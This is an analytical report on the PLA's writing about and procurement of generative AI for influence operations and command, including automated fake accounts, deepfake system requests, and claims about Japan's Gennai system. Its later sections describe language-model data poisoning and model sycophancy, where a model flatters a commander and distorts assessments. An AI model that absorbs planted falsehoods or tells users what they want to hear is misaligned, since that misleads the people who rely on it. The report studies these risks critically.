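These doubts matter much more for command than for propaganda. Baughman told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, that lives depend on how an army applies generative AI, so "absolutely you need to have that trust". A commander who acts on an invented enemy position may lose a battalion, while an operator who posts an invented fact from a fake account may lose the account. In a disinformation campaign, the invention may even be the purpose. A model with poor data on naval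 combat can still write about Taiwanese housing prices. Trouble with puns and allusions is more relevant to propaganda, because a clumsy joke can reveal that the writer is foreign. Even so, Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects models to improve on what the PLA has now, since PLA writers have long complained that their own people have poor foreign-language skills and a weak grasp of other cultures.

### Censorship as a handicap

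Baughman adds that the Party's own censorship restricts what an approved model can do. In a small example from Zhou and his co-authors, Chinese experts asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, and it answered "China". An officer who lets such a model post by itself risks publishing something his superiors consider a political offense.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks this could slow adoption. Even China's covert propaganda abroad seems to stay within talking points the Party accepts, so the PLA and other agencies may avoid generative AI for fear of trouble at home. They could instead train politically reliable models, but he expects these to perform worse. Political reliability is a particular handicap in covert persuasion, because a fake Taiwanese voter who never criticizes Beijing and changes the subject when others do will not fool people for long.

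The handicap is probably not decisive. The Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, not a military unit's private software. The PLA can also adapt a foreign model that anyone may download. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024) reports that Chinese researchers did this with Meta's Llama. The remaining obstacle is the caution of officials who would have to answer for the output. It may be serious, but a determined leadership could remove it by order.

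Censorship may help with slower forms of influence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA author who urged Beijing to release models with a deliberate pro-Party slant. But he points out that China's rules for public chatbots make such a slant very likely, and that foreigners who use these products would be exposed to it too.

The less objective intelligence reports that Recorded Future is concerned about would add to an existing problem. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes the way information reaches China's senior leaders as a structural weakness of Chinese military intelligence. A model that summarizes reports for a commander can't recover information that subordinates were afraid to include.

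### How large a part of the discussion

Influence operations are a fairly small part of PLA Daily's coverage of AI. Takagi reviewed all of the newspaper's roughly 370 articles on military theory from 2023 and found that 132 of them, or 36 percent, referred to the military use of AI. He then counted the articles that discussed each of four main applications.

| Application of AI | Articles | Share of the 132 on AI | Share of all 370 |
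|---|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | 30% | 11% |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | 20% | 7% |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | 11% | 4% |
| Situational awareness | 10 | 8% | 3% |

Articles on decision-making outnumber those on cognitive operations by almost three to one. Some authors expect language models first to find historical battles that resemble a commander's problem, then to write whole operational plans, and finally to direct the fighting. Foreign readers who know the PLA's writing on ChatGPT only through translated essays about brainwashing and color revolutions will underestimate how much of it concerns decision-making.

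The 14 articles concern AI of every kind, including recommendation software and deepfakes, so even fewer must be about language models. But the line between decision-making and cognitive operations is blurred, because PLA authors also use "cognitive" for a commander's understanding of the battlefield. Mao's article could reasonably go under either category.

The count also leaves out some of the most explicit proposals, which appeared outside PLA Daily. Chen Changxiao's article came out in Military Digest, Zhou's in a technical journal on command systems, and Long and Zhou's in a magazine for military journalists. Takagi probably included the PLA Daily essays of March 21, April 4, April 13 and May 9, because they all appeared on a Tuesday or Thursday, when the paper usually prints its military theory. PLA Daily is for the whole army, so its editors have good reason to print more about command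 and drones, which concern most officers, than about covert propaganda, which concerns a few specialist units.

The number of articles also doesn't show how much the PLA spends on a capability or how urgently it wants it. Influence operations need more secrecy than logistics programs, so a military that was serious about them might publish less on the subject. That argument is dangerous, though, because it lets an analyst treat either many articles or few as signs of a large program. Beauchamp-Mustafaga noticed that researchers in the Strategic Support Force, the branch that then ran the PLA's information operations, had published relatively little on generative AI. He drew the more natural inference, taking this as one sign that the PLA was not yet developing the technology for influence operations.

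### Li Bicheng and the evidence of use

Beauchamp-Mustafaga takes the PLA's interest more seriously than Takagi's numbers would suggest, mainly because of one engineer, Li Bicheng. Li spent his career at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University, which is civilian. He no longer lists a PLA affiliation, but he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding. RAND devoted a separate study to him in 2024.

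By 2016, Li was designing a system to create and distribute false content for what he called "online public opinion struggle". He and a researcher from Base 311 co-wrote the June 2019 article that called for automated fake accounts. In it, they acknowledged that the PLA's posts were mechanical and took no account of differences in age, occupation or personality, and that platforms easily identified and deleted them. In October 2020, Li and three colleagues published a model of a system in which software would write and deliver the content.

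Li's work is better evidence of intent than a newspaper essay, because he described a practical problem and spent years designing a solution, with military funding and a co-author from the unit that would use it. He did this before ChatGPT existed, so he was not following a trend. Language models supplied the large quantities of convincing text that he lacked. But his published design doesn't show that a working system exists, and his career alone can't show how many other researchers the PLA pays to do the same work, or whether Base 311 ever used anything he designed.

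Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified in February 2024 that he had found no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations. He offered three possible reasons: open sources may not reveal such use, the PLA may be slow to adopt new technology, or it may have decided that the tools were not worth the trouble. He was confident only that the PLA could adopt the tools if it wished. Zhou and his co-authors had estimated in April 2023 that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT, and that the military industry was far behind those companies. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought this lag hardly mattered, because even the original ChatGPT would have been more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs.

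Other Chinese actors seem to have already begun using generative AI in influence operations. Microsoft reported in September 2023 that accounts it suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations had been using AI-generated images since about March, and that real users responded to them more than to earlier material. In December, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described a network of YouTube channels that used synthetic voices to praise China and criticize the United States, and drew an unusually large audience. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, officials there accused China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, of making videos with artificial presenters to attack President Tsai Ing-wen. Those videos reportedly attracted little attention. None of the three sources identified the PLA as the operator.

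## 2025 and 2026: poisoned data, flattering models and evidence of what the PLA is building

In 2023, PLA authors worried mostly about the companies that make language models. On October 29, 2026, PLA Daily published an essay about outsiders who tamper with the models through data poisoning, which means placing false or slanted material where it will enter a model's training data. In *捍卫历史真相 不容“数据投毒”* ("Defend historical truth, no 'data poisoning'"), Lu Hao (卢昊, 2026) accuses Japan's right wing of feeding falsified wartime history to leading international models so that they repeat it. Lu, a civilian who directs a research office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls this a carefully planned "cognitive war".

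Lu alleges that right-wing groups pay people to make videos that smear China, and that Japan's Foreign Ministry helps finance the business. Lu also says that Gennai, an AI system for Japanese officials, draws on documents that start in May 1947 and so omit the invasion of China and the judgment of the Tokyo war crimes trial. In Lu's account, officials use Gennai to write policy papers, which the builders of worldwide datasets collect as highly credible. Models trained on this material then present a falsehood as an "algorithmic conclusion", ordinary users don't notice, and the public gradually forgets what Japan did. Lu thinks the purpose is to clear the way for Japan to rearm.

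Science and Technology Daily and the website of People's Daily attacked Gennai in mid-September, before the military press took up the story. On October 9 the Foreign Ministry condemned the Japanese right's "black-box operations", as Qilu Evening News (齐鲁晚报) reported in *日本右翼黑手伸向AI，历史真相不容“投毒”* (2026), and state television followed four days later. Lu's essay is number 29 in a PLA Daily series on Japan's "new militarism". It is good evidence that the newspaper joined a national press campaign, but much weaker evidence of what officers think about language models. The day after the essay appeared, the PLA's English-language site published a version, *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026), which leaves out Lu's closing threat that whoever tolerates data poisoning will suffer the consequences.

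### Checking the claims about Japan

A China Central Television commentary attributes the claim about paid videos to the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun. It cites the newspaper for a price of 5,000 yen for a 30-second AI-made video that falsifies the history of the invasion, plus 1,000 yen per thousand views for negative content about China. The commentary also cites Japanese budget figures that put the Foreign Ministry's spending on "strategic overseas communications" since 2015 at more than 56 billion yen. Lu connects the payments to this budget and writes that the ministry's money sustains the video trade. Neither he nor the broadcaster offers evidence that the ministry paid any video maker, and a foreign ministry has many other uses for a communications budget.

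Gennai does exist. Japan's Digital Agency, in *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), announced a trial for about 180,000 government employees from May 2026. All the Chinese accounts mention that its archive starts in 1947, but the date has an innocent explanation. Gong Qian (龚茜, 2026), in *历史不容篡改！日本给AI“投毒”大错特错*, lists the contents as Cabinet decisions, records of the Diet (Japan's parliament), and official gazettes issued since the present constitution took effect in May 1947. The Diet in its present form first met that month, and one of Gennai's main purposes is to help officials draft answers to its members, so an archive of what governments have told the Diet would naturally begin then. It would also cover Japan's admissions of guilt, such as the 1995 statement, approved by the Cabinet, in which Prime Minister Murayama Tomiichi apologized for colonial rule and aggression.

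Lu's critique also depends on confusing what a model learned in training with what it looks up. An essay from People's Daily Online explains that Gennai connects to Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and adds a searchable collection of about 18 million pages of Japanese government documents. Its author concludes that, on questions about the war, the system can use only postwar official texts. But leaving a document out of the collection does not remove anything Claude learned from Anthropic's training text, which surely included a great deal about Nanjing and the Tokyo trial. The Digital Agency's list of applications, *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧* (2026), shows a general chat tool that runs on Claude and Amazon's Nova, and a separate tool for searching past government answers in the Diet. The search tool does justify a smaller worry, that an official who drafts a new answer from old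 ones may repeat the government's line without seeing the evidence against it.

Text from Gennai could reach the world's datasets, but this next link can hardly explain any damage so far. Digital Today reports that the system runs on a closed government network, and that when a minister used it for a Diet answer, his staff checked the facts and he approved the text. Such answers become public, so a developer could later train on them. But the large trial was only five months old when Lu wrote, and the Digital Agency's page *Government AI GENAI* dates the prototype of its dedicated tool for drafting Diet answers to October 30, the day after his essay appeared.

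The evidence of damage consists of a few phrases. Chinese reports say that some models called the clash of July 7, 1937, which began the full-scale war, a "Japan-China military conflict", reduced the Nanjing Massacre to the "fall of Nanjing", and described the invasion of Southeast Asia as "concern for southern resources". The reports do not name the models or give the questions. Wu Xian (吴限), who repeated the charge in People's Daily on December 1, adds that the models gave these answers to questions in Japanese. "Fall of Nanjing" is also an ordinary Japanese name for the capture of the city in December 1937, so without the question it is unclear whether the phrase obscured the massacre or correctly answered a question about the battle.

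A systematic audit could settle this. Ortu, Yook and colleagues assembled 500 contested events from 45 countries to test models for historical revisionism (*Preserving Historical Truth*, 2026). Finding revisionism would not prove poisoning, though, because Japanese nationalists have published denials of the massacre for decades, and a model could absorb them from the web without anyone planning it.

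An October 16 commentary by the blogger Chaoyang Shaoxia (朝阳少侠) claims that the Japanese right secretly inserted thousands of forged items into LAION-5B, but gives no evidence. LAION-5B is a public collection of links to captioned images that developers have used mainly for image programs, so tampering with it would be an unlikely way to change what a chatbot writes about Nanjing.

Researchers have, however, documented the general mechanism elsewhere. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. The audit found material from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites that is almost certainly meant to shape models' answers, and from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of companies that run fake news sites with pro-Beijing content. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight,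 Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that government control of the media already affects models' answers through the training data. On that evidence, a government with a large, obedient press has less need of secret forgeries, because the press's ordinary output can influence models' answers.

### From the maker's instrument to an outsider's victim

Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan argued in April 2023 that a model's opinions are its developers' opinions. Lu's essay hardly mentions the developer. It describes a model that readily accepts false information, a weakness that somebody in a third country exploits without the developer's consent. If Lu is right, Chen and Xu overestimated how much control an American company has over its product. An American company would also share China's interest in keeping the forgeries out.

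The proposed remedies changed accordingly. Chen and Xu wanted China to build its own systems, while the experts whom Global Times interviewed in October 2026 wanted foreign companies to remove false material from theirs. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that those companies were fully able to identify and filter the material but might not want to. He called on their governments to regulate them, and on Chinese companies to publish regular assessments of the values in foreign models. His confidence in filtering is hard to reconcile with Lu's description of contamination that spreads unnoticed. Filtering would also require someone to decide which history is correct for every model, which is the kind of control by companies and governments that PLA authors denounced in 2023.

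Chinese commentators still make the older charge. Gong and the People's Daily Online author both object to Gennai's use of Claude because Anthropic treats China as an adversary. A July 2026 book review by Zhang Taofu (张涛甫) in PLA Daily endorses the view that the West still dominates the internet and that China must fight for control of the narrative there, though it doesn't mention language models. Japanese officials have a fear much like Chen and Xu's. A government source quoted in Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* worried that foreign models learn "data that's unacceptable from Japan's point of view".

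Chinese authors have also begun to consider what data poisoning could do to China's own tools. In 2025 the civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (贾子方 and 王栋) warned that a model that trains on or consults polluted web pages will repeat and multiply their errors. To show how easy it is to produce such pollution, they had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, write ten false news reports about extraterrestrial life. Guo Bingxin (郭秉鑫) applied the idea to war propaganda on the news site Guangming Online in September 2026. If an enemy slips in examples that label anger as fear, or war-weariness as high morale, a propaganda system will misjudge its audience and target it poorly. Guo writes that one's own tool then becomes the opponent's agent. This scenario is more useful to a military planner than Lu's, because it concerns a system the planner might run.

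### The commander's mind

PLA Daily has also warned about sycophancy, a danger that can arise without enemy action. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. It comes partly from tuning models on people's choices between sample answers, because people often prefer the answer that agrees with them. In June 2026, an article in the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems, according to Liu Zhen's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* in the South China Morning Post. A flattering model could distort its assessment to support a plan the commander has already chosen, and ignore the alternatives. The article warns of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

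Here the danger is to a PLA officer's own thinking. The newspaper said a model might enclose its user in an "information cocoon", the term Chen Changxiao and his co-authors had used three years earlier for what they hoped to build around foreign audiences. In November 2023, according to Recorded Future, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had suggested the opposite effect, that generative AI could help intelligence analysts notice their own biases.

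The warning is sensible for any army, but the PLA has a special reason to take it seriously. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that by January 2026 Xi Jinping had removed five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Officers who have seen their superiors removed may be reluctant to contradict those who remain. If the software also endorses whatever a commander proposes, he may not find out that his plan is bad.

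On November 24, 2026, PLA Daily's "Military Forum" carried a much more hopeful essay by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (张光山 and 孟广腾). It is about "cognition" only in the sense of understanding a battlefield and deciding what to do, and it doesn't discuss public opinion or propaganda. Zhang and Meng argue that commanders used to piece together scraps of intelligence but now have far too much, so machines should remove the noise. They want software to estimate the probability of each enemy move, and commanders to accept a good enough plan in time instead of looking for the best one too late. They also argue that if the enemy destroys a command post, soldiers, drones and other headquarters that share information can carry on.

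Zhang Guangshan and Meng expect the machine to sometimes directly contradict the commander's intuition or propose a plan he never considered. That would be valuable, but a sycophantic model fails to do it, and they do not discuss sycophancy, although the same newspaper had raised the problem five months earlier. They also trust the system to correct itself when new facts disprove its conclusions, which assumes that the enemy isn't feeding it false information.

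A more senior author, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, used both meanings of the word in an essay in China Military Science, a leading Chinese defense journal. Zhu heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. In August 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA published an account of the essay that appears to be a translation of a Bloomberg report. By this account, Zhu wrote that cognitive warfare, in contrast to the traditional physical domain, will be the foundation of advanced combat capability. He wanted the PLA to use AI to get ahead of its opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. The first two are about commanders, and his reported practical recommendations are also mainly about command: collecting enormous amounts of combat data, using algorithms to produce the best plans, and automating decisions in real time.

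Zhu's rank and the journal's standing give his essay more weight than most of the newspaper commentary. But his words reached InternetUA's readers through at least two translations, so the phrase "cognitive warfare" may not match his exact wording. He also goes further than PLA Daily usually does in supporting automated decisions. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases. The number of articles stating that a human commander makes the final decision when an operation uses AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

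Lim's counts only modestly support the idea that the newspaper has turned from influence to command. Articles related to AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over those years, a factor of 2.6, while those linking AI to command roughly tripled, so coverage of command grew only a little faster than coverage of AI as a whole. Command was already the larger theme in Takagi's sample from 2023. The June and November articles continue an old preoccupation, and their attention to flattery is the main new element.

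### Requests and prototypes

The PLA's own requests to suppliers are the best public evidence of what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Several concern the cognitive domain, in the sense of persuasion and deception.

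One buyer wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages. The system was to replace faces in existing videos and generate new scenes with voices. Another buyer wanted a module to detect such forgeries, with four detection models and three sets of test data. A third request was for a system that would use a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyze the targets of cognitive operations. Another request was for a platform to simulate how information and opinion spread through online social networks.

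These requests are much better evidence than a newspaper essay, because someone in the PLA had to specify a product and invite companies to supply it. They also go beyond the evidence Beauchamp-Mustafaga had in early 2024, which showed interest but no sign of development. Still, a request does not prove that a company won a contract, that it delivered a working product, or that a unit used it. Most requests in the sample had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues read as a sign of experiments and prototypes.

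The purpose is sometimes uncertain too. A system that studies how people react to events could support an operation against Taiwan or help control opinion at home. One buyer wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet, which suggests the second use. The study does not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so it can't show what share of the PLA's interest is in influence. Other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation of any one document, because the documents are no longer online and the study withholds citations to them.

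The firmest evidence about language models in particular concerns intelligence work. For its 2025 report, Recorded Future studied patents, procurement records, research papers and contractors' statements. It judges that the PLA has likely bought generative AI to process open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources, and scientific and technical intelligence. It also judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. Its evidence that these models serve intelligence purposes is a contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool, and Recorded Future warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. The patents are weaker evidence of use, because an application can describe a system nobody has built. In one application from December 2024, a state-owned defense institute proposed training a military model on material that included intercepted signals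 and reports from human sources.

Researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences adapted ChatBIT, a prototype, from Llama 13B, an early version of Meta's downloadable model. Cheung reports that they designed it for open-source intelligence and military conversation, and that it beat Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of the same model, on two standard measures. Those measures mostly reward an answer for sharing words with a reference text, so a high score doesn't mean that an intelligence officer could rely on the model. In one example, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly and Vicuna-13B described it incorrectly. Recorded Future describes a June 2024 study, apparently of the same project, in which the researchers thought that current language models made up too much to be used directly in open-source intelligence.

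A team at AVIC, an aviation company in China's arms industry, also used Llama 2 in simulations. The model chose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made quick adjustments, and the team reported scores about 25 to 31 percent higher. The work didn't involve persuasion, but it shows how easily a military laboratory can adapt a foreign model despite Meta's ban on military use, and a propaganda unit could do the same.

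### Influence in use

There is less evidence of actual operations, and it rarely links them to the PLA. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Beijing now uses generative AI in its disinformation campaigns against Taiwan, but do not name a military unit behind them. Their example of cognitive targeting already under way, which did not require a language model, is China's publication of personal details, including identification numbers, of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom it accused of separatist propaganda.

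One PLA outlet demonstrably and openly reaches chatbot users. *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* (Furuta, 2026) describes a study for the Japan Institute of International Affairs. In August 2026, the study put 15 questions about disputes between China and Japan to nine models, ten times each in Japanese, English and Chinese, and asked for yes-or-no answers with sources. The answers agreed with Beijing's position 16.8 percent of the time in Japanese, 21.6 percent in English and 33.8 percent in Chinese.

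One question was whether the Japanese government's view of history shows a revival of militarism, which is the theme of the PLA Daily series that includes Lu's essay. In English, 62.2 percent of the answers were yes. Xinhua, People's Daily and the PLA's own website were among the sources cited most often, while only 2.2 percent of the answers cited a Japanese government site. The study did not test whether the answers were correct or whether China had set out to influence the models. Ordinary publishing could explain the result, since Chinese state media write about the subject constantly in English and the Japanese government apparently publishes little that the models can cite.
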